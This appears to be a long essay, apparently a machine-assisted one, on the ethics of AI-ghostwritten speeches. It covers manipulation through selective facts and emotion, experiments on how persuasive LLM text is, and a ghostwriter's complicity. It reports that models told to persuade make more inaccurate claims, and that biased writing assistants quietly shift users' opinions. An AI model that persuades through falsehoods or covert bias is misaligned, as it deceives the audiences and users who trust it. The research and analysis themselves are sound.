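The second version is also deceptive, although each fact in it is true. Listeners will probably conclude that the plan endangers two thousand people a year and that the board is offering nothing in return. Every speech leaves things out, and a one-minute speech leaves out nearly everything, but that doesn't excuse leaving out the facts that would change listeners' minds, which here are the figure of thirty-eight and the ambulance crews. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on manipulation makes a similar argument about "nudges", subtle changes in how a choice is presented. A man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

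The third version need not give anyone a false belief. The residents know that the emergency room was open when Hale fell and that its hours made no difference to him. Their fear of not being found after a fall may fit their circumstances, but it has no bearing on this vote, so the passage fails the second part of the test for emotion. The passage also fits an early definition of manipulation by Joel Rudinow, which includes playing on a person's supposed weakness as well as deception.

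The first version passes, with one reservation. It includes the point in the board's favor, but it appeals to the audience's feelings only through a boy whom everyone in the room can see. Anyone the new crews save next year would be just as real, though nobody at the meeting can say who that will be. A strict critic could say that the boy draws more attention than one case deserves. That seems too demanding for a speaker who openly opposes the plan and has already told the audience what the crews would do for them.

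### Manipulation without a manipulator

A human ghostwriter who brings up Arthur Hale to frighten the residents intends to affect them, but a language model that writes the same four sentences may have no intention toward them. On the traditional view, deception requires an intention to deceive, and many accounts of manipulation also require some intention. It would follow that the model's paragraph was harmless until somebody planned to use it, which is hard to accept when the words are the same.

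Human cases already weaken the requirement that a manipulator consciously intend to manipulate. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan manipulates them into feeling guilty without consciously intending to.

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) sets out an "indifference view", on which influence is manipulative when it serves a goal and the means were not chosen to show people their reasons. The view does not require intention, so it can apply to a website that makes a subscription hard to cancel, which has the function of keeping customers whatever its designers had in mind. It also covers a politician, imagined by Moti Gorin, who uses sound arguments only because they happen to win votes.

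Requests to an assistant often fit this description. When Andy Burnham's aide asked ChatGPT to make a speech "a little more emotive", the aide specified an effect on listeners but not which emotion the facts supported. That doesn't make the resulting speech manipulative, since the emotion ChatGPT added may have been one the facts supported. But the case shows a weakness in the indifference view, which judges a text by why its words were chosen. Two speakers could deliver the accurate paragraph about the boy word for word, one because it shows what is at stake and the other because it polls well, and on this view only the second would be manipulating the audience. Klenk acknowledges the danger of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

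*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues that whether an influence is manipulative depends on what explains it. A stranger's appearance might happen to tempt a man to binge drink, but that effect does not explain why the stranger looks that way. A recommendation algorithm, however, shows people extremist videos partly because such videos get them to watch more than they would rationally choose to, so it manipulates them even if no engineer wanted that.

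A ghostwritten draft fits this pattern less well. Developers adjust language models using people's ratings of their answers, and the speaker accepts or rejects the draft. If a frightening line survives because somebody liked it, that person was probably a rater or the user, not a frightened resident. The speaker provides the link to the audience, and may ask for five versions and keep the one that will scare people. A speaker who does this intends to scare them, even if the model never did.

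In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) defines deception and manipulation only by their effects. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the publicly available information on the question and had enough time to think. It is manipulative if it does the same to their choices. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that closing the emergency room at night will cost lives, and would say 60 percent after reading everything. By this definition, a speech that lowers her estimate to 20 percent is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 95 percent, because both are further from 60 than 30 was.

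The definition needs no theory of what a model believes or wants, and it works well for selective truth. Tarsney's example is a news channel that reports an endless series of crimes by members of one group without saying that the group commits more crime than others. But the definition can give the wrong result for emotional appeals. If the pensioners would have opposed the closure anyway after a week of study, the paragraph about Hale did not move their votes in the wrong direction, so it does not count as manipulative. If most residents would have supported the closure after the same study, the honest paragraph about the boy could count as manipulative. Tarsney chose to judge outcomes because people can reach the right view through a shortcut, and an honest process can still mislead them. For speeches, it makes more sense to use his definition for the factual claims and the fittingness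 test for the emotions.

Tarsney also argues for holding AI-generated text to stricter standards than human speech. People tolerate a lawyer who says "I am confident that you will find my client innocent" without being confident, because they expect this and can allow for it. He doubts that the same tolerance is safe when a system can produce misleading material in huge quantities, or with more skill than listeners are used to. The concern about quantity is weaker for one person's speech, but even a single paragraph can raise the concern about skill.

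People who test AI systems have reached a similar position for practical reasons. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on auditing such systems, defines deception as material misrepresentation relative to a set of reference facts, because an auditor cannot determine intentions from a transcript. An auditor using this definition would catch an invented figure in a draft but would probably miss the misuse of Arthur Hale, because the paragraph misrepresents nothing and the transcript of a ghostwriting session ends before an audience hears the speech.

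A speech text can be manipulative even if its author did not intend to manipulate anyone, in the sense that it gives listeners a false picture or a misplaced emotion. Whether anyone has behaved badly is a separate question, which depends partly on intention and carelessness.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* raises the concern that if AI systems become far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful, finding an argument convincing will be weaker evidence that it is right. A listener who suspects that an assistant could have written an equally stirring speech for the other side has less reason to trust the one she has just heard, even if it was honest and free of manipulation.

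### Timing, setting and authority

A speaker can also make an innocent text manipulative without changing a word. The resident could, for example, keep the accurate paragraph about the boy until the evening after the funeral of another local child, who drowned, and read it minutes before the vote. The listeners would be grieving a death that had nothing to do with the emergency room, and they would have no time to separate that grief from their feelings about the boy. Fatigue can have a similar effect. Michael Cholbi suggests that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, which is a reason to distrust a stirring speech held back until the fourth hour of a meeting.

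Setting can add pressure that the text lacks. If a minister reads the same paragraph in church and then asks everyone who will vote against the closure to stand, the people who stay seated face their neighbors' disapproval. The request to stand makes the occasion manipulative, even though the paragraph is still fair.

Authority is more complicated because it is often a good reason to believe someone. Aristotle observed that people believe a trustworthy speaker more readily on almost every subject, and completely where there is no exact knowledge and opinions are divided. Most political and moral questions are of this kind. Tarsney argues that such trust need not be manipulative, even when people believe a speaker without deliberating, as long as they would endorse the resulting beliefs on reflection. The doctor who treated the boy deserves special attention when she says how quickly he needed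 help. If she reads a paragraph about the county's finances in the same tone, the audience may defer to her more than her training justifies.

Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. On that view, the same sentence can be acceptable from a campaigner, because people expect campaigners to pressure them, but manipulative from a doctor or minister they trust for advice.

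A ghostwriter may know little about the circumstances in which a speech will be delivered. A human aide can learn that the vote has moved to the night after a funeral and suggest a different speech, but an AI assistant that has already written the paragraph will find out only if the speaker comes back and mentions it. When the speaker does describe the occasion, as the one at the retirement home did, the ghostwriter knows about it while writing and can no longer regard the text as an innocent one that somebody might later misuse.

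## How persuasive AI-written words are, and what a human speaker adds

Since 2022, researchers have run many experiments on whether AI-written text changes people's minds, and have found shifts of about 2 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. In most of them, participants read the text on a screen and knew nothing about its author. The audience of a ghostwritten speech hears it from a person they can see and often know, so applying these results to speeches takes some inference.

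### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to read either a persuasive message or, in the control group, an irrelevant text, and everyone rates the policy again. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if support ends up at 58 among those who read the message and 55 in the control group, the message raised support by about 3 points. Without a control group, researchers could mistake ordinary drift in people's answers for persuasion.

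Researchers often describe shifts in readers' answers in percentage points, but a 3-point effect is the average shift, not the percentage of readers who changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 3 points, or one reader in ten may have moved by 30 while the rest stayed put. Some studies instead report the shift in standard deviations, as a fraction of the usual spread in people's answers. A follow-up survey weeks or months later shows how much of the effect has lasted.

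*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI can change what people do as well as what they think, for instance by getting them to sign a petition, but that the effects on attitudes and behavior were uncorrelated. A speech that raises support for a policy in a survey might therefore not get anyone to vote.

### Written messages

A speech is more like a written message than a conversation, because its text is usually fixed before the audience hears it. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested short messages written by OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and by ordinary people on 4,829 Americans in late 2022. The AI's messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 for the human messages. They raised support for an assault weapons ban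 by 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the human messages. Both differences between the AI and human messages were small enough to be due to chance.

Some participants read a message that another person had picked from five AI drafts. These messages raised support for the smoking ban by 5.0 points and for the weapons ban by 2.4. Across both topics, picking from five drafts added just under one point, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A speaker may gain a little by asking for several drafts and using the best one, but this evidence is weak.

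Other early comparisons also came out roughly even. In 2024 Anthropic found that arguments by its best model at the time, Claude 3 Opus, were about as persuasive as arguments by human writers. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Results varied widely between studies, and the search ended in May 2025, so the pool leaves out the newest models. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) predicted that larger models would add little to the persuasiveness of static messages.

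Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) later found a bigger effect in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They showed some of their British participants a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and their figures imply that the message alone moved readers by about 7 points. Better models may not explain the gap, because Bai and colleagues studied a different country and different issues. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, though people probably change their votes less easily than their views on a policy they have barely considered.

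The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an OpenAI experiment that was closer in form to a speech. Audio clips voiced by the model had 78 percent of the effect of clips by humans, and a week later the AI clips' effect had vanished. A ghostwritten speech has a human voice, but these clips had both an AI script and an AI voice, so the result doesn't show how much of the shortfall was due to the script.

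### Conversations

The largest effects come from conversation. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 people chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai report that three rounds of messages raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points, and that about a third of that remained a month later. According to Science in Poland, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. The effects reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where fewer people would have had settled opinions. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, much as people at a rally know the candidate will.

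Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study was far larger, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations were more persuasive than written messages, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. After a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one.

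*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people. The study compared AI models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Compared with a neutral chat, the models moved people by about 14 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the canvassers by 6.9. In a separate test with real money, people who talked to the AI gave Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who talked to canvassers.

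Most of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

An AI assistant's speed in drafting a speech saves time only for the speaker, because 294 words take about two minutes to read aloud whoever wrote them. The assistant can still supply facts that the speaker would never have found, but the speech cannot respond to a listener's particular objection.

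Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, it slipped in arguments against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered an argument. A speaker, by contrast, has an audience that came to listen. But Velez and colleagues note that politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade, and a political meeting is likely to be full of them.

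### What makes a model more persuasive, and less accurate

Training can make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study used a second model to predict which of a dozen or more replies would move a person most, and had the chatbot send that one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of models whose weights anyone can download, and raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. It added only about 0.6 points for leading commercial models. The training developers do for their own purposes can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain the study's results predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

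The models were also more persuasive when told to argue with facts and evidence, with an effect of 10.6 points, than when simply told to be as persuasive as they could, with an effect of 8.3. Some instructions based on psychological theory, including one to reframe the issue in moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that an instruction to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT substantially less so.

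Tailoring the message to the individual added little, 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Earlier work had suggested a larger effect. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated messages that matched their political ideology as more persuasive, but someone can find a message persuasive without changing their mind. A speech to a mixed audience cannot be tailored to each listener, and these results suggest that this makes it only slightly less persuasive.

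Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its accuracy fell to 62 percent, from 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. More likely, a model that tries to use more facts gets more of them wrong.

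In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. A speaker who asks an assistant for more facts may get a more persuasive speech with more errors, and cannot count on the audience to catch them. The risk may also differ by party. Vargiu and Nai report that in the election experiments, the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates.

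These findings mostly concern policy arguments in typed text. Emotional appeals were among the less persuasive strategies in the election experiments, but text chat is a poor way to test them. The paragraph about Arthur Hale would affect its listeners mainly because they knew him and could hear the speaker say his name.

### An AI draft under a person's own name

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing ghostwriting. The researchers asked British adults for their opinions on political proposals and had each person write a paragraph defending those opinions. An AI model then wrote another paragraph from the person's rating, notes or own text, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs, usually lightly. They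 preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 percent of cases, and about half the time they said this was because it expressed their opinion better.

Readers who did not know about the AI then judged the writers from one version or the other. The AI-assisted paragraphs made the writers seem 23 points more informative, 8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, and slightly less angry. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make their views look more extreme, but warning them that it tends to do so did not make them edit more. The distortions were about half as large when the AI reworked a full paragraph as when it started from notes or a rating, which is a practical reason for a speaker to write the first draft.

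In June 2026 the team tested persuasion on 7,996 new readers. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points more than the writers' own paragraphs. In a separate game with real money, readers also entrusted about 1.6 pence more, out of 20, to the writers of the AI-assisted text.

The AI version was 2.9 points more persuasive when the AI had greatly changed the impression the writer made, but no more persuasive when it had changed that impression little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come from distortion rather than from AI assistance itself. That conclusion may be premature, because the AI also changed weak writing more than strong writing, so the larger gains might have gone to people who write badly. In that case, an assistant would help a nervous tenant more than a practiced politician. Either way, a speaker who insists on a draft that sounds exactly like her probably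 gives up some of its persuasive advantage.

The writers had little at stake and did not choose their topics. Someone who has to speak to an audience might edit more carefully, but the New Brunswick legislator Bill Oliver evidently did not.

### What a trusted speaker adds

In a classic experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students read identical articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources (*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, 1951). The articles attributed to trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later.

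One influential theory of persuasion, which Hölbling and colleagues summarize, holds that people who are willing and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the credibility of the source. On this theory, a congregation that trusts its minister may examine a sermon less closely than strangers examine a paragraph in a survey, and that trust would make both good arguments and made-up statistics more persuasive.

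Experiments on AI persuasion provide little evidence about how a trusted speaker changes the effect of AI-written words, because they mostly involve strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their 2026 study and note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. In the eight-week experiment, people who already trusted the chatbot were persuaded somewhat more than those who did not (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The case for having a trusted speaker deliver an AI's words therefore depends on several inferences, and researchers have tested only some of them.

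| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| AI-written text changes the opinions of people who read it | Measured repeatedly, mostly in online surveys |
| An AI draft persuades more than the person's own text | Measured by Röttger and colleagues for short political paragraphs |
| A credible source makes the same text more persuasive | Measured with human-written text |
| A trusted speaker makes an AI-written speech more persuasive | Inferred from the links above |
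| The AI's advantage survives being read aloud in a hall | Inferred |
| The effect of a speech fades at about the same rate as that of a conversation | Inferred |

The measured effects may not add together. Readers in the Röttger experiments knew the writers only from a paragraph, so a more confident paragraph could change their whole impression. People who have known a councillor for twenty years already have an opinion of her competence, and one polished speech will probably change it less. The speech could even count against her if she sounds like somebody else.

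A trusted speaker also gets people to listen at all. Unlike the chatbot in the eight-week experiment, a minister with 150 people in church each week doesn't have to wait for a natural opening. Having their attention may matter more than any difference between two drafts.

### Whether audiences can tell

In one of Bai and colleagues' experiments in late 2022, 94.4 percent of people who read AI messages thought a human had written them, as did 94.7 percent of people who read human messages, so readers could not tell the two apart. Readers have grown more suspicious since then. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 31 percent of people who saw an unlabeled AI-written policy message thought AI had written it, 39 percent thought a human had, and the rest were unsure.

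However, asking the question may make people suspicious. In two experiments by Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague, described in an account from the University of Michigan, more than 1,300 Americans judged people by AI-generated personal messages, such as an apology sent by email. When nobody mentioned AI, most participants did not consider that it might have written the message, including those who used AI for their own writing. People listening to a speech usually hear no mention of AI either.

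*Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) tested AI text attributed to real people. The researchers took questions and answers from thirty episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC program on which politicians and other guests answer a live audience. According to PsyPost, they had a language model answer as the real panelists, drawing on a collection of 520 audience questions. British citizens rated the AI's answers as more authentic than the panelists' actual answers. The comparison favored the AI because off-the-cuff answers look untidy in writing, but attaching a known name to AI text did not make it sound false.

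None of this involved listeners who knew the speaker. A widow's friends know how she talks and might notice a phrase she would never use, while members of a legislature expect everyone to use prepared language. Jake Auchincloss guessed that his colleagues in the House had noticed nothing, but he had no way to check. By contrast, the essay *Don't let AI give your eulogy* describes AI-written wedding vows after which "the room applauds but nobody cries". That is one writer's impression, and vows written without AI can also be dull.

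### The speaker as the first person persuaded

The first person to read a ghostwritten speech is the one who will give it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

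Later work extended this to more contested questions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that in two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' stated attitudes moved toward the position of the assistant they had used. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told the magazine that few people realize chatbots are pushing them to think a certain way.

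In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI assistant's suggestions influence what people write. They interviewed 19 people while showing them replays of their writing sessions, and analyzed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The assistant made a suggestion whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then spent their effort judging the suggestion and building on it instead of searching their own memory for ideas. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

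These assistants were deliberately biased, which makes their influence easier to detect but probably stronger than that of an ordinary assistant. They also completed sentences as people typed, whereas a speaker more often asks for a whole draft and says which side to take. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either took a favorable view or gave a balanced one. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A biased assistant can therefore influence people who set out to discuss a topic with it, as someone preparing a speech does.

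The effect on speakers is less clear when the assistant argues for a view they already hold. Röttger and colleagues showed that AI drafts make people's opinions look more extreme and that people accept those drafts as their own. They did not report whether the writers' opinions shifted to match the drafts. If they do shift, a speaker could sincerely argue for a slightly stronger position than the one she held before using the assistant.

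### From points to listeners

Suppose 200 residents attend the meeting about closing the emergency room at night, and one of them reads a speech against the plan that an assistant drafted. Assume that the listeners' opposition to the plan is spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that two people sit at each point, and that anyone above 50 will vote against it. If the speech raises everyone's opposition by 3 points, about what Bai and colleagues found for a short message, the six people who were between 47 and 50 will change their votes. The other 194 will vote as they would have done anyway. In general:

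listeners changed = size of audience × average shift ÷ 100

The speaker would have changed some of those six votes with her own words. The figure for the assistant's contribution is the 1.41 points by which AI-assisted paragraphs beat the writers' own, which comes to about three people in the hall. If a thousand speakers each gave such a speech to a different audience of 200, the totals would look like this:

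| | Average shift | One hall of 200 | 1,000 halls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole speech | 3 points | 6 listeners | 6,000 listeners |
| What the AI draft adds to the speaker's own text | 1.41 points | about 3 | about 2,800 |
| That addition a month later, if 40 percent of it lasts | 0.56 points | about 1 | about 1,100 |

The 40 percent comes from conversations with GPT-4o, and the effect of a speech may fade faster. The estimate also assumes that opinion is evenly spread. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations changed 21 percent of answers to a yes-or-no question. At that rate, a 3-point shift would change about 12 votes in this hall instead of 6. But their chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view, while many people at a public meeting already agree with the speaker. If all 200 had come because they opposed the closure, the speech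 would change no votes, though it might persuade more of them to turn out.

The thousand speakers will not all be on the same side, either. If 600 argue against closures and 400 argue for them, and the assistant helps both sides equally, its effects in 800 of the halls cancel out, leaving a net effect of about 560 listeners out of 200,000. The effects won't cancel this way if one side uses assistants much more than the other, or if the model writes more persuasively for one side.

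## Whether the writer is responsible for what the speaker says

If an AI-drafted speech misleads voters, the speaker is responsible because the speaker made the claims. The ghostwriter's responsibility is less clear. Speechwriters have often thought that they aren't responsible for what the speaker says. Richardson describes the first rule of their trade as "the words aren't yours; you don't speak them, you don't own them".

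A person is responsible, in this sense, if they have to answer when something has gone wrong. John Gardner's encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* defines legal responsibility in much the same way. The responsible person may be punished or ordered to pay compensation, depending on their answer.

### The case that only the speaker answers

The argument for holding only the speaker responsible is that speakers choose freely whether to give the speech, know what is in it, can change any line, and adopt the text by delivering it. The argument also relies on the principle that when people do something freely and knowingly, they alone are responsible for it, not whoever made it easier.

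The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the principle its best-known form when they wrote that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. The House of Lords relied on it in *R v Kennedy*, which *Causing trouble* (2007), a blog post on criminal law, quotes at length. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The judges held that Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter, because Bosque knew what he was doing and chose to do it. They quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who accepted that urging people to act may make them much more likely to do so, but denied that it causes the act "in the sense in which one causes a kettle of water to boil".

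By the same reasoning, a ghostwriter only prepares the text, and the speaker decides to use it. This matches how people ordinarily think about causes. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on experimental psychology and finds good support for Hart and Honoré's view that people look for causes in abnormal events and voluntary choices. But this habit could still mislead people about who is responsible.

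### Objections to the premises

The premise that the speaker chooses freely is the safest one. The law makes exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people under duress, and a few speakers are in a similar position, such as an official who must read out the minister's text or lose her job. But the pressure on her comes from the minister. A hired speechwriter seldom has that kind of power over a client, and an AI assistant has no power to dismiss a speaker from a job.

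Speakers do not always know the text. Bill Oliver, the New Brunswick legislator, evidently had not read his closely. A speaker who hasn't read a speech has not made an informed choice to say what is in it. The speaker is still at fault for not reading it, but the ghostwriter's defense is weaker, because only the speaker's informed choice relieves the writer of responsibility.

Other speakers read every word but cannot judge whether it is right. A tenant without a lawyer, for example, may read out an assistant's account of the housing code at an eviction hearing. The law also makes exceptions for deception and mistake, and it treats someone who tricks another person into doing harm as having done it directly. Gardner gives the example of officials who deceive young offenders into thinking they are supposed to vandalize some yachts. A strategist who feeds false figures to a trusting candidate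 is in the same position as those officials. When an assistant invents a figure, nobody may have set out to deceive the speaker, but the speaker is still acting on a mistake that came from the ghostwriter.

Speakers can nearly always change the text, but they often leave it alone. In experiments by Röttger and colleagues, people edited fewer than a quarter of the paragraphs that an AI had written for them. Being able to change a bad line is a reason to blame the speaker for keeping it, but it doesn't excuse the ghostwriter for writing it.

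The speaker's adoption of the text may not reduce the writer's responsibility. Gardner observes that a second person's intervening act is clearly part of what happened, but that it is hard to see why it should subtract from the first person's contribution. If one person writes a libelous letter and another signs it, both can be responsible for all of it.

The principle has limits. Hart and Honoré applied it to a second person who is not acting in concert with the first, but a ghostwriter and a speaker usually act together. Kennedy's case also differs from a misleading speech because Bosque took the risk himself, while an audience has no say in whether a speaker misleads it. Kennedy could not be an accomplice to Bosque's injection because injecting heroin was not a crime in Britain. *Causing trouble* points out that where using the drug is a crime, a supplier in his position would be guilty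 of assisting it. Williams argued that the law developed the idea of an accomplice because it does not regard people who instigate a crime as causing it. So even if the speaker's free choice means that the ghostwriter did not cause the speech, the ghostwriter may still have helped with a wrong.

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, rejects the principle outright. Suppose you want an innocent enemy dead, and you either ask a friend to kill him, thinking there is a 60 percent chance the friend will do it, or build a machine to kill him that works 60 percent of the time. Bazargan-Forward thinks that if the enemy dies, the basis of your liability is the same in both cases. The opposite view depends on the belief that free choices have no causes, which Bazargan-Forward considers untenable. Paying someone to lie is likewise morally equivalent to lying, even though only the speaker has told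 a lie.

Defenders of the principle don't need that belief. The judges in *Kennedy* described informed adults as "autonomous beings able to make their own decisions", and people's decisions can be their own even if they have causes. Respect for a speaker's decisions is a good reason for a ghostwriter not to overrule them, but a weaker reason to think the ghostwriter isn't responsible for the speech, since the people who may suffer are in the audience.

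### Complicity without making a difference

In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. They distinguish it from joint wrongdoing, in which each person is fully responsible. A candidate and a strategist who invent a smear together are joint wrongdoers, while an aide who later polishes the wording when told to is complicit.

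The threshold for complicity is low. According to the book review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, Lepora and Goodin want people to recognize early on that they have a case to answer, but deny that complicity is always wrong. Oskar Schindler, for example, contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. A speechwriter who stays with a demagogue to tone down the speeches also contributes to them, but may be right to stay.

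The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people can be complicit in a harm even if they made no difference to it. Under his Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make". Kutz opposes this principle to the familiar ideas that people answer only for harm they made a difference to and that they answer only for events they control. In the bombing of Dresden, for example, a crew member could truthfully say that his plane had no effect on the number of people killed. But *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* maintains that the crew member has a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa does not.

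Kutz also imagines Miriam, a pacifist whose university research is funded by the Defense Department and is likely to be used in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer objects that he relies too much on psychology, because some people are good enough at rationalizing to live comfortably with such an excuse. Pauer-Studer would ask instead whether their description of their job is coherent, given the purpose of the practice they take part in. A speechwriter who claims only to supply words fails that test, since the purpose of a speech is to affect the people who hear it.

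### Weighing a ghostwriter's part

Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree and give a formula for how much blame it deserves. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, presents it in this form:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Helpers' responsibility depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew the act was wrong. How much they contributed depends on factors such as how essential their help was, how close it was to the harm, and whether anyone could reverse it.

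The speaker at the retirement home used the paragraph about Arthur Hale to frighten residents into opposing the night closure of an emergency room. If a campaign speechwriter wrote it voluntarily, knowing what it was for, responsibility is 1. Badness might be 0.4 and contribution 0.5. If the writer is fairly keen to win this way, shared purpose might be 0.5, and blame comes to 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. If the writer dislikes the tactic and merely complies, shared purpose is 0 and blame falls to 0.2.

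These scores are invented, but they show a flaw in the formula. Shared purpose adds the same amount of blame however bad the wrong is, so eagerness to frighten pensioners would add as much blame as eagerness to incite a massacre. The factors are more useful as a checklist, with replaceability listed separately from the rest of the contribution.

| Factor | A campaign speechwriter | An AI assistant |
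|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Wrote the paragraph and may have suggested using Hale | Wrote the paragraph from what the speaker supplied |
| Knowledge | Probably knows the residents and the facts about Hale's fall | Has whatever the speaker typed, including the residents' fear |
| Shared purpose | Probably wants the plan defeated | Follows the request; philosophers dispute whether it has purposes |
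| Replaceability | The speaker could find another writer, with some trouble | The speaker could open another assistant in seconds |
| Seriousness of harm | Some frightened people and votes cast for a bad reason | The same |

Lawyers disagree about what state of mind makes someone an accomplice. Bazargan-Forward reports that the American judge Learned Hand required an accomplice to aim for the crime to succeed, while others think it is enough to know that one's help will make the crime possible. Lawson (2013) argues that people deserve blame for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it. If complicity requires wanting the wrong to happen, an assistant may never be complicit. If knowledge is enough, its complicity depends largely on what the user has typed. The speaker at the retirement home gave the assistant plenty of warning, but a user who asks only for a short speech against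 night closures gives it none.

The human and the assistant differ most in how easily they could be replaced. Lepora and Goodin give more weight to help when the wrong could not easily have happened without it, and an assistant's help with an ordinary speech is rarely that essential. But almost any speech could have had another writer, so if replaceability were a complete excuse, hardly any ghostwriter would be complicit. Gardner discusses a similar case in which someone sells a gun to a killer who could have got one elsewhere. The seller still contributed to the killing, because the killer used that gun.

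Whether someone else would write the speech matters more for judging how much good a refusal would do than for judging whether the ghostwriter took part. When the possible harm is grave, as with a sermon urging diabetics to stop taking insulin, even a small chance of preventing it is a good reason to refuse. It's harder to justify refusing to write a slightly one-sided speech about parking when the user can get the same speech elsewhere.

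### How speechwriters see their duty

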